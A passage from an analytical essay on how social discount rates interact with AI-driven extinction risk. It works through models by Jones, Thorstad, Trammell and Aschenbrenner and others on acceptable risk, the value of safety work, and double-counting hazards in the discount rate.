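With γ = 1.5, lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% reduces p* from 0.278% to 0.080%. The logarithm of p* changes by only about a fifth, so T rises thirtyfold mostly because it is inversely proportional to ρ. Removing 0.1 percentage points of AI risk from a ρ of 0.2% would raise T from about 3,600 years to about 7,700.

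These dates mean something different if ρ is risk instead of impatience. A planner whose entire 0.2% rate is background hazard cares about people 3,567 years from now as much as about people today, but thinks there is only a 0.08% chance that anyone will be alive then. If half of that hazard is AI risk, the chance rises to 2.8% without AI, so far more is at stake when AI determines the date.

A hazard that builds up after the takeover gives a similar result. In one version, the AI hazard rises with consumption towards an upper limit. With γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the highest limit the planner accepts falls from 0.015% a year at ρ = 5% to 0.00016% at ρ = 0.2%. It also falls with γ = 1, from 2.0% to 0.4%. So unless AI also saves lives in some other way, patience makes a planner accept more risk only when all the danger comes at the start and utility has no ceiling.

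### If AI also makes people live longer

Jones allows for that possibility in the scenarios where AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Writing R₀ for the total discount rate without AI and R_A for the lower rate with it, Jones's formula for unlimited consumption becomes

p* = 1 − (R_A/R₀)·(1 − p₀*)

where p₀* is the cutoff when AI leaves the death rate alone. Jones's results follow.

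| Scenario | γ | Cutoff, death rate unchanged | Cutoff, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, R₀ = 2% | 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 10% growth, R₀ = 2% | 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, R₀ = 2% | 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption, R₀ = 2% | 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, R₀ = 0.55% | 2 | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| Unlimited consumption, R₀ = 0.55% | 3 | 0.9% | 91.0% |

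The last two rows describe a planner who gives great weight to the future. This planner is the most cautious in the table if AI only makes people richer, but accepts a 91% chance of extinction if AI also halves the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers R by half a percentage point whatever its starting value, so an R₀ of 0.55% falls to 0.05%, an eleventh of what it was.

Jones describes longer life as being "in the same units" as extinction risk. Because utility from consumption is bounded, extra consumption adds little once people are rich, but an extra year of life still adds a full year of wellbeing.

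The 91% cutoff depends on an assumption about births. Jones keeps the number of births per person constant, so the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After a thousand years there are about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI, and Jones's planner adds up the wellbeing of them all. Jones acknowledges this concern and gives a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The population then doubles only once, and a planner who does not discount accepts a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the assumption is unimportant. The second example does support the claim that large risks can be worth taking, but changing the assumption lowers the cutoff from 91% to 50%.

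If births fell enough to keep the population the same size, the gain would vanish because, as Growiec and Prettner showed, individual deaths would then drop out of the discount rate. Longer lives would mean fewer new lives, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would count no benefit, and the cutoff for γ = 2 would go back to 3.1%. The 91% figure comes from the same method, and most people would probably think something is wrong with a method that gives no value to doubling everyone's lifespan.

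In slides from 2025, Jones says that a planner would still accept a 25% risk in exchange for halved mortality even if the social discount rate fell to zero. Houlden's version with two discount rates, one for a person's own later years and one for later generations, helps explain this. Someone with an impatience of 1% and a death rate of 1% discounts the rest of life at 2%. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5% and makes the life worth a third more, which justifies a risk of about 25%. Every generation gains in the same proportion, so the planner's rate for later generations hardly matters, and neither does any AI risk mistakenly included in it. However, mistakenly adding 0.5 points of AI risk to the rate that people apply to their own lives would lower the risk justified by halving the death rate to 20%.

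All these results depend on treating extinction as no worse than the same expected number of ordinary deaths, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. A planner who considered extinction twice as bad as losing the same lives one at a time would accept half the one-off risk in every case. The 30.4% in the table would become 15.2%, and the 91.2% would become 45.6%.

### If AI lowers the background hazard

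Jones's formula also covers an AI that reduces extinction risk from other causes, because a lower background hazard reduces R just as a lower death rate does. The problem with births does not arise here, since preventing extinction adds years to the human future regardless of how many people are born each year.

Suppose AI permanently lowers the yearly hazard, cutting R from 0.2% to 0.15%. With γ = 2, v = 6 and g₀ = 2%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 1.3% in exchange for unlimited wealth for everyone. Including the lower hazard raises that cutoff to 26%.

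In this case, a double count makes the planner too cautious. If 0.1 percentage points of R are AI risk that the model also counts as a one-off risk, the correct rates are 0.1% without AI and 0.05% with it. AI then halves R instead of cutting it by a quarter, and the cutoff rises from 26% to 50%. The double count understates AI's benefit because it shortens the expected future in the model even when AI removes the other dangers.

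If a modeller adds the extra 0.1 points only to the future without AI, the result is much worse, because R appears to fall from 0.2% to 0.05% and the cutoff rises to 75%. The modeller is then counting a danger that AI creates as one that AI removes.

The 26% cutoff also depends on the lower hazard lasting forever. If AI cuts R from 0.2% to 0.15% for a century and the hazard then returns to its old level, the cutoff falls to about 5.7%. This is still more than four times the cutoff for an AI that only makes people rich.

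AI could instead make the other dangers worse. Growiec and Prettner give the examples of AI designing deadly pathogens and helping a nuclear war to escalate. If AI permanently raised R from 0.2% to 0.203%, the planner would refuse it even if it carried no one-off risk, because the increase of 0.003 percentage points a year is more than the 0.0026 the planner would accept in exchange for unlimited wealth.

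Growiec and Prettner think this matters little because the danger from AI is probably several orders of magnitude greater than the background hazard that AI could remove. But Ord, whom they cite, estimates that the two hazards are similar in size. If he is roughly right, AI's effect on other dangers could matter as much as the danger from AI itself.

### When the planner can wait

The cutoffs so far apply to a planner who must adopt AI now or never. If safety research is making AI less dangerous, the planner can also wait, and ρ affects how much risk remains when the planner adopts it.

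Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has no impatience. The planner only wants humanity to survive, and a successful launch removes the background hazard. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch but exposes humanity to the background hazard for another year. If the launch risk falls by a fraction r each year, the planner should launch once it is down to

p = h_B/(h_B + r)

With h_B = 0.1% and r = 10%, this is about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be rational.

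Including AI risk in the background hazard makes this planner launch too early. The planner waits until the launch risk is below 0.8% when using Ord's figure of 0.077% for everything except AI, but launches at 1.8% when using his total of 0.182%, which includes AI. The danger from the planned launch does not belong in h_B, but a danger from other people's AI systems does if the new system would protect against it.

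Binder also points out that a government worried about its own survival would use a higher hazard rate than the one humanity as a whole faces. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war would accept a risk of about 9% to launch. Humanity would face the extra danger, while much of the benefit would go to that government.

Houlden finds that lower discount rates favour longer pauses. If the AI hazard falls by about 10% for each year of pause, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. A planner who lowered ρ by taking AI risk out of it would therefore pause longer and accept less risk when the pause ends. Houlden later found that the code had missed the best answer in some cases, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact pause lengths.

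For a planner who considers only people alive today, patience can instead raise the acceptable risk. Bostrom compares an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence with about 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well. Without discounting, developing it now raises life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Discounting for impatience at 3% a year lowers the cutoff to 44%, because most of the extra years are far away.

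Bostrom's discount rate excludes the ordinary chance of dying. A 40-year life expectancy corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, and a modeller who also included this in the discount rate would get a cutoff of 49% instead of 97%. Here too, double counting makes the gamble look worse, because the main benefit of superintelligence in this model is a longer life.

When Bostrom's planner can wait, the effect of discounting depends on how good life would be after the launch. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If life after the launch is longer but no better, a planner without impatience launches when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and one with an impatience of 3% waits until it is 15.1%. If life would also be twice as good, the planner without impatience launches at 18.9% and the impatient one at 24.7%. An impatient planner gives little weight to extra years that would come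 centuries from now, but is reluctant to delay a better life that could start at once. With these numbers, impatience leads to an earlier launch, at a higher risk, once life after the launch is more than about 23% better than life before it.

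## How separating the rates changes the value of reducing risk

Preventing extinction saves the whole future, so a planner values it at the discounted total of all later wellbeing. If ρ wrongly includes AI risk, that total is too small and the planner undervalues safety. An impatient planner undervalues it by about a tenth, while a very patient one can undervalue it by more than nine tenths.

### What survival is worth

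With constant wellbeing, eliminating a permanent AI hazard raises the value of the future from 1/(ρ + h_A) years of present wellbeing to 1/ρ, so it is worth the difference:

1/ρ − 1/(ρ + h_A)

A modeller who has also put h_A into the discount rate uses ρ + h_A instead of ρ, and so calculates only a fraction ρ/(ρ + 2h_A) of the true value. The table uses an AI hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Correct ρ | Value of eliminating the hazard, counted once (years) | Counted twice (years) | Share of the true value |
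|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 7.6 | 83% |
| 0.2% | 167 | 83 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 167 | 33% |
| 0.02% | 4,167 | 379 | 9% |

At ρ = 0.1%, the double count lowers the value of the future with AI by a third, but it lowers the value of eliminating the hazard by two thirds. The second loss is larger because eliminating the hazard removes only one copy of the AI risk and leaves the other in the discount rate.

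The error is smaller for a one-off risk. Preventing a 1% risk of immediate extinction is worth 1% of the future, which is 10 years at ρ = 0.1%. If the rate also includes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk, the planner values prevention at 5 years.

### How much safety a planner chooses

A planner who undervalues survival will also spend too little on it. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology determines the most that people could consume, and the planner gives up part of this to lower the extinction hazard. Let V be the value of the future, given that humanity has survived so far. If γ is above 1, yearly utility cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1), so

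V ≤ 1/(ρ(γ − 1))

With their values of γ = 1.5 and ρ = 2%, the ceiling on V equals 50 years of the best possible life. V comes close to it only when people are very rich and the hazard is far below ρ. For people that rich, a constant hazard of 0.1% a year lowers V by about 5% if ρ is 2%, but by half if ρ is 0.1%.

The planner gives up consumption until the wellbeing lost from a little more sacrifice equals the value of the extra safety. In the model, the hazard is proportional to x^β, where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifice. For a given level of technology, the hazard the planner chooses is then proportional to

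V^(−β/(β + γ − 1))

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β = 2, which makes the exponent −0.8. Doubling V then lowers the chosen hazard by 43% rather than 50%, because each further sacrifice lowers utility more than the last.

Near the ceiling, V is inversely proportional to ρ, so the chosen hazard is proportional to ρ^0.8. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive this relationship but do not apply it to double counting. The percentages below are new calculations from their formula, and the second column uses a much higher β.

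| ρ with AI risk in it | Corrected ρ | Fall in the chosen hazard, β = 2 | Fall in the chosen hazard, β = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.9% | 4% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 43% | 50% |

The response in the last row is somewhat smaller if the hazard is about as large as ρ, because V is then well below its maximum.

The higher β comes from an appendix to the paper. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated that spending $400 billion on safety over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting the risk by at least a twentieth for about 0.06% of world consumption implies a β of at least 87. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose β = 2 mainly to make their graph clear.

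The two values of β give similar falls in the hazard but very different cuts in consumption. When ρ is corrected from 0.2% to 0.1%, the planner cuts consumption by a further 24% if β is 2, but by only 0.8% if β is 87. The higher β probably applies only to the first and cheapest safety measures, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim it holds for large sacrifices.

In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until about 25 years from now. Until then, a lower ρ has no effect on the hazard, but it makes spending start sooner. A correction that raised V by 5% would bring the start forward by up to a year and a half, and one that doubled V by up to 23 years.

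### Other dangers also shorten the future

Some discounting for extinction is correct here. If an engineered pandemic is likely to kill everyone next century, saving humanity from AI this century gains less. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, makes this point with a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. Each century of human life has a value v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century. (This v is not the value of a year of life, and this r is not the consumption discount rate.) The expected value of the future is

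v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if extinction risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose that safety work lowers this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. If humanity survives, this century and those after it have an expected value of v/r, where v is the value of one century of human life. Multiplying the two gives f·v. The r cancels because a higher risk per century leaves more risk to remove but shortens the expected future. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than one century of human life.

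Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad concludes that believing in high risk weakens the case for putting enormous value on reducing it.

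The cancellation depends on the work reducing every kind of risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad splits the total risk, r, into a biological part, b, and everything else. Lowering this century's biological risk by a fraction f is worth f·b/r centuries, so a larger risk from other causes makes the same work less valuable.

Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion biosecurity programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had proposed as an illustration. They assumed the programme would lower biological risk by 1% and that extinction would cut off a million years in which ten billion people would be alive. Under one of their models, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that the programme works for only one century and includes the other risks. The cost then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000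 if the total risk is 20% per century, or between $1,800 and $5,000 if it is 1%. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

Thorstad's correction counts each danger only once, so it is not a double count. A modeller who also discounted the future for the same 20% risk would mistakenly increase the cost a second time, roughly doubling it again.

Preventing a 1% one-off AI risk is worth about 13 years to a planner with no impatience who uses Ord's background hazard of 0.077% a year. With the superforecasters' 0.008%, it is worth 125 years. Adding Ord's AI hazard to his background hazard by mistake would lower the 13 years to about 5, so disagreement about the size of non-AI dangers can matter more than double counting.

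Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. In Thorstad's model, this holds for small, fixed reductions in the danger but not for removing it altogether. Suppose ρ is 0.1% and the AI hazard is permanent. Lowering that hazard by 0.01 percentage points is worth 26 years if it starts at 0.1% a year, but only 11 if it starts at 0.2%. Eliminating it is worth 500 years in the first case and 667 in the second.

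### Dangers that pass

Thorstad's simple model, like a constant discount rate, assumes that the danger never ends, but much of the risk from AI may come during the development of the first systems more capable than people.

If a planner's other discounting comes to 0.1% a year, a future with steady wellbeing is worth 1,000 years. A one-off AI risk of 10% lowers this to 900 years. A permanent AI hazard of 0.1% a year gives almost the same chance of extinction in the first century, but it lowers the value to 500 years because the danger continues in every later century.

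| How long an AI hazard of 0.1% a year lasts | Value of the future (years) |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 909 |
| 500 years | 684 |
| 1,000 years | 568 |
| Forever | 500 |

A planner who treats the one-off risk as a permanent hazard overvalues AI safety, because eliminating the risk seems to be worth 500 years instead of 100. The planner also undervalues protection against other risks. Preventing a separate 1% risk of extinction after AI's arrival is worth 10 years if the AI danger has passed, but only 5 if it continues at 0.1% a year.

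A modeller who double-counts a one-off risk both multiplies the future by 90% and discounts it by an extra 0.1% a year, which leaves 450 years. Eliminating the one-off risk then appears to be worth 50 years, half its true value.

Thorstad considers the possibility that risk will fall, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and then drops permanently. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of lowering this century's risk by a tenth.

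| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Without any later fall in risk, the same work would be worth 0.1 centuries. Safety work today can therefore be enormously valuable, but only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.)

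Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this way. People who think extinction risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Greater wisdom might help, but he finds nobody who explains how it would lower the risk a hundredfold or more. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the risk in Ord's estimates. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period.

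The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up that argument in a reply to Thorstad. It suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence that nobody could challenge might permanently suppress the other dangers, and gives a subjective estimate of 5% or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. The post also argues that AI is dangerous mainly during the transition to superintelligence. If humanity survives that transition, most of the risk may be over, though some could remain unless a safe system gained a lasting advantage over its rivals.

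The distinction between a transition and a lasting danger seems right, but it does not establish how low the later risk will be. The table shows that most of the value of reducing risk depends on that later level.

### Dangers of unknown size

Superintelligence might also turn out to be impossible, or much safer than people fear. A planner who averages the possible hazard rates undervalues the future, as with the disagreement over Stern's 0.1%.

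Suppose again that other discounting is 0.1% a year, and that AI is equally likely to add no hazard or a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year. The future is worth 1,000 years in the first case and 333 in the second, an average of 667. A planner who instead uses the average hazard of 0.1% would value the future at only 500 years.

The two methods differ because the planner would learn from survival. If humanity lasts a thousand years, the hazard is probably zero, since a hazard of 0.2% a year would have had an 86% chance of killing everyone by then. The correct discount rate therefore falls with time.

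| Years from now | Chance that the AI hazard is 0.2%, given survival | Discount rate for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.200% |
| 500 | 27% | 0.154% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.124% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.104% |

The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument for declining rates. In 2001 he assumed that uncertainty about the discount rate follows a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail that allows only positive values. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rate for year t is

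μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

Under Weitzman's method, the discount rate for an uncertain extinction hazard declines over time from the mean hazard towards zero, as *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains. For a hazard with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.07%, the formula gives a rate of about 0.05% after 2,000 years. With no impatience, the future is then worth about 2,000 years, compared with 1,000 for a certain hazard of 0.1%. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, hazards very close to zero are likely enough to make the expected length of the future infinite.

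Weitzman applied his argument to disagreement about the right discount rate for money, which is more controversial than applying it to extinction hazards. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the rate rises with time instead of falling if the planner compares projects by their expected value at a distant date rather than today. This problem doesn't arise for extinction hazards, because the chance that people are alive in year t is an ordinary probability that stays the same whichever date the planner uses to compare projects.

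Double counting also understates the value of eliminating risk in this setting. In the example where the AI hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%, learning how to eliminate any hazard would be worth 333 years, the difference between 1,000 and 667. A modeller who had also added the average hazard of 0.1% to the discount rate would value it at only 125 years.

The most general reply from Thorstad's critics also relies on uncertainty. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, argues that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation". Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% after this century. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 2.1 centuries, 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to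 stay high.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also argues that, for the long future not to matter, its probability would have to fall as fast as its value rises. In the example above, the safer future adds less than the rest of the calculation only if the chance of reaching it is below about 0.05%.

Thorstad replies that even a small probability needs evidence. He considers a lasting fall in risk implausible to begin with and thinks its defenders have offered too little support for it. His demand is fair, since a planner who puts the probability of such a fall at 1% instead of 0.01% will value safety work almost 18 times more highly. But his critics need only a small chance, and putting that chance below 0.05% would take considerable confidence about the next thousand years.

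### When growth lowers later risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect risk to rise and then fall. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory that pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich.

In the model, new technology makes people richer but also raises the extinction hazard. At first, people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts the danger, and the hazard rises by 2% a year in the simulation. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of the consumption that technology makes possible. In the long run, possible consumption grows by 2% a year and actual consumption by 0.8%, while the hazard falls by 0.4% a year.

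This fall is fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In that case, the value of the future levels off while the value of extra consumption keeps falling, so the planner keeps buying more safety. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level and extinction is eventually certain.

The discount rate ρ affects when the hazard peaks and how high it is afterwards, but if γ is above 1, it does not affect how fast the hazard declines in the long run. Late in the simulation, making people twice as rich lowers the hazard by 13%, while halving ρ lowers it by 43%. The formulas therefore imply that correcting ρ from 2% to 1.9% lowers the hazard as much as ten years of growth would, and correcting it from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers it as much as about 140 years of growth. Making people twice as rich has the same effect as halving ρ only if γ is 3, and has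 a larger effect if γ is higher.

If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual extinction, and ρ determines how long humanity is likely to last. With ρ = 2%, humanity has about a 10% chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000. With ρ = 0.2%, the chance is about 79%, and lowering ρ to 0.1% raises it to 89%.

A modeller who includes AI risk in the discount rate ρ partly contradicts this result, because the AI risk included there never falls. If ρ is 0.2% and half of that comes from AI, the planner would undervalue a safe and wealthy future by half even after the AI danger had disappeared.

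Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually lowers total risk when the danger depends on the level of technology. Humanity spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In their simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 65%. Stopping growth would leave the hazard at a positive level forever, making extinction certain eventually. In the December 2025 version, they add that faster progress can also bring forward technologies that reduce the danger directly.

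Thorstad calls this probably the best argument that risk will fall, but he has several doubts. One is that risk came from consumption in the earlier Aschenbrenner draft he was responding to, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The 2024 version makes technology a direct source of risk, which largely resolves this objection.

He also worries that safety technology can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If that is false, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero.

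Thorstad also doubts that governments will choose the best policy. Each country bears only part of the loss from extinction and would prefer that others pay to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

The argument is even weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. In Jones's AI models, each advance carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, so faster progress leaves the total risk unchanged. Stopping before the next advance avoids its risk. If simultaneous advances are more dangerous than the same advances in sequence, faster progress can raise the total risk. A planner may still prevent this by spending more on safety, particularly if one precaution, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, covers many experiments at once.

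Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also applies only to growth that speeds up dangerous and protective technologies together. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the rest of technology accelerates. In that example, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely at the slower pace, but the acceleration makes extinction certain.

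## What remains of the discount rate once extinction risk is removed

A modeller who represents AI risk explicitly should leave it out of ρ. What remains depends on whether the planner accepts impatience. If the planner rejects it, as Stern did, only the background hazard is left. If the planner keeps some impatience, ρ may hardly change, because extinction risk was probably only a small part of it. Whether to include impatience is mainly an ethical choice, but some models also stop giving usable answers when ρ is very low.

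### The planner who rejects impatience

The background hazard has a natural part and a human-made part, and the natural part is much easier to estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base their upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year on how long our own species has survived. They get a tighter limit from the genus *Homo*, which also includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals. The genus is about 2 million years old, and it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long at a hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, so the true natural hazard is probably lower.

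The looser limit of 1 in 87,000 a year may be safer to use, because the genus survived even though the Neanderthals and other species in it did not. But the choice matters little here, since even the looser limit is only about 0.001% a year.

This method covers natural dangers that nobody has identified, which a list of asteroids and supervolcanoes would miss. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for the bias of looking back on a past in which we survived raises their upper limits on the hazard by less than a factor of two, if the development of science depends on a single lucky step. If the hazard were high, the few species that reached that step would have reached it quickly and would look back on a short past. The method fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

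Humanity has no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so estimates of human-made extinction risk depend on judgement. The table uses the estimates from Ord and the 2022 forecasting tournament, excluding their figures for AI.

| What the background hazard includes | ρ with no impatience | Expected length of the human future, without AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, at the limit of 1 in 870,000 | 0.0001% | 870,000 years |
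| All causes except AI, superforecasters | 0.008% | 12,500 years |
| All causes except AI, tournament experts | 0.040% | 2,500 years |
| All causes except AI, Ord | 0.077% | 1,300 years |

Which row applies also depends on the model. If AI is the only explicit danger in the model, ρ can still include the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as long as AI policy does not affect them. In the 2024 draft by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the explicit hazard already covers all human technology, so a planner without impatience would have to use the first row, which would lower the draft's ρ from 2% to about 0.0001%.

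### When total wellbeing becomes infinite

A very low ρ can make the total value of the future infinite. If γ is below 1, utility eventually grows at about (1 − γ)g a year, where g is the growth rate of consumption. The weight on each year's utility falls at a rate of ρ. The total is finite only if the weight falls faster than utility grows, and Growiec and Prettner therefore require

ρ > (1 − γ)g

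With γ = 0.7 and their growth rate of 1.75% without AI, ρ has to be above 0.525%, which is more than five times Stern's figure. If AI raises growth to 30%, ρ has to be above 9%.

Their results for γ = 0.7 show what happens when a modeller ignores this condition. At ρ = 1%, the future with AI has infinite value and the future without it does not, so the planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction below 100%. At ρ = 0.2%, both futures have infinite value, and Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison "not defined". If AI instead brings certain extinction at a known date, the future with AI has finite value, and at ρ = 0.2% the planner rejects AI no matter how late that date is.

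A small correction to ρ can move a model from one of these cases to another. Suppose a modeller with γ = 0.7 removes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk from a ρ of 0.6%. At 0.6%, the planner would accept almost any risk of immediate extinction, but at 0.5% the model cannot be used to rank the two futures.

With γ = 1, utility rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, so any positive ρ gives a finite total. Any positive ρ also gives a finite total when γ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling. At ρ = 0, the total is infinite for every γ if humanity never goes extinct and life stays worth living.

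Population growth makes the problem worse, because a planner who counts everyone subtracts the growth rate from ρ. If the background hazard is 0.08% a year and the population grows by 0.5% a year forever, the remaining rate is −0.42%, and the total is infinite even if γ is 2.

Raising ρ just to get a finite answer would be a mistake, since an inconvenient infinite sum is no reason to think that later lives matter less. It would be better to revise the assumption of endless exponential growth. At 1.75% a year, consumption would multiply by about 10⁷⁶ in ten thousand years, which is physically absurd. If growth in consumption and population eventually stops, the total is finite for any positive ρ. Most estimates of γ are also above 1, and in that range consumption growth does not make the total infinite.

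### Caring more about people close to us

Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern for considering only an impersonal ethics, in which a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever receives it. They point to a tradition, going back to David Hume, which holds that people have special reasons to care about those close to them. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting. A mother, for example, has a reason to help her son that a stranger lacks. If people may also care more about their children than about their distant descendants, a planner acting for them could discount the wellbeing of later generations. Beckerman and Hepburn think this view is close to what most people around the world believe.

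The philosopher Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, develops this idea as "discounting for kinship". (The title quotes Stern, who wrote in 2008 that the argument had some traction.) Mogensen argues that a man can care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking that the stranger has a lower moral status. Likewise, a planner who discounts for kinship need not think that people matter less because they are born later.

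The argument does not give a rate, but we can calculate the rate that a given attitude would imply. If our concern halved with every generation of 30 years, i would be 2.3% a year, and if it fell by a tenth, i would be 0.35%.

Mogensen discusses two objections from Parfit. The first is that kinship does not excuse inflicting grave harm on strangers. Mogensen replies that kinship does affect the morality of harm, because most of us would have a much stronger reason not to divert a runaway trolley towards our own child than towards a stranger. Parfit's second objection is that our concern does not keep falling by the same proportion forever. I may care much more about my children than about my great-grandchildren, but hardly more about descendants 900 years from now than about those 930 years from now. This seems to me to describe correctly how people feel. It matters a great deal for extinction,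 because most of what a patient planner could lose lies in the distant future. A constant i that fits our feelings about the next few generations would discount later ones far too heavily.

Greaves reports a more general reply, that a person can believe all wellbeing is equally valuable without accepting a duty to produce as much of it as possible. Parents, for example, may spend money on their own children even if a charity could do more good with it. On this view, partiality limits what morality can demand of us. It belongs in a separate rule about which choices are permissible, because a discount rate would misrepresent it as a difference in value.

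### Ranking infinite futures

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a more technical argument, which concerns the infinite sums that Ramsey had to avoid. He considered rankings of endless sequences of wellbeing, with one level for each generation, and set out conditions that a sensible ranking might satisfy. One was continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in wellbeing should not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. He found that any ranking that meets all the conditions must discount later wellbeing.

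Some critics give up continuity instead. Others, as Greaves notes, say that humanity will eventually go extinct, so planners never face an endless sequence. Partha Dasgupta's reply is the most useful for a modeller. He says that even if Koopmans's argument succeeds, an arbitrarily small discount rate is enough, and Greaves gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year as an example. Any realistic background hazard is far larger than that, so the argument gives no reason to add impatience to a rate that already accounts for extinction.

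Dasgupta's reply assumes that each generation's wellbeing has an upper limit, so it does not work for every AI model. A model with γ = 0.7 and endless growth still needs a ρ above 0.525%.

### How much a zero rate would demand

The third argument is that a planner without impatience would ask too much of people alive today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under assumptions that seem plausible, they would have to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations. Greaves observes that this is harder to accept than a duty to give to the poor, because the people who benefit would already be richer than those making the sacrifice.

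The simplest growth model, in which output is proportional to capital, gives a similar result. If capital earns a return of r, the best share of income to save is

(r − ρ)/(γr)

With r = 5% and γ = 1.5, the planner saves 67% of income at ρ = 0, 53% at ρ = 1% and 40% at ρ = 2%.

Mintz-Woo hopes that discounting for risk can answer this objection without appealing to impatience. He fears that, with no discounting, living people would become "slaves to the future". But at his own rate of 0.12%, the planner in this simple model still saves 65% of income, because the extinction hazard is too small to make much difference.

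Other economists respond by changing γ. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, taking it from people today to give to richer people later is not worthwhile. In the same model with ρ = 0, raising γ from 1.5 to 4 lowers the savings rate from 67% to 25%. Faster technological progress can also reduce how much a planner chooses to save, since later generations will be rich anyway.

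The required spending on safety can be even more extreme. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a planner with ρ = 2% spends nothing on safety today. With ρ = 0.0001% in the same formula, people today have to give up about 98% of their available consumption. That leaves them with about a fifth of the level at which the model treats existence as no better than extinction. The planner would make their lives worse than not existing in order to protect an expected 870,000 years of very good lives.

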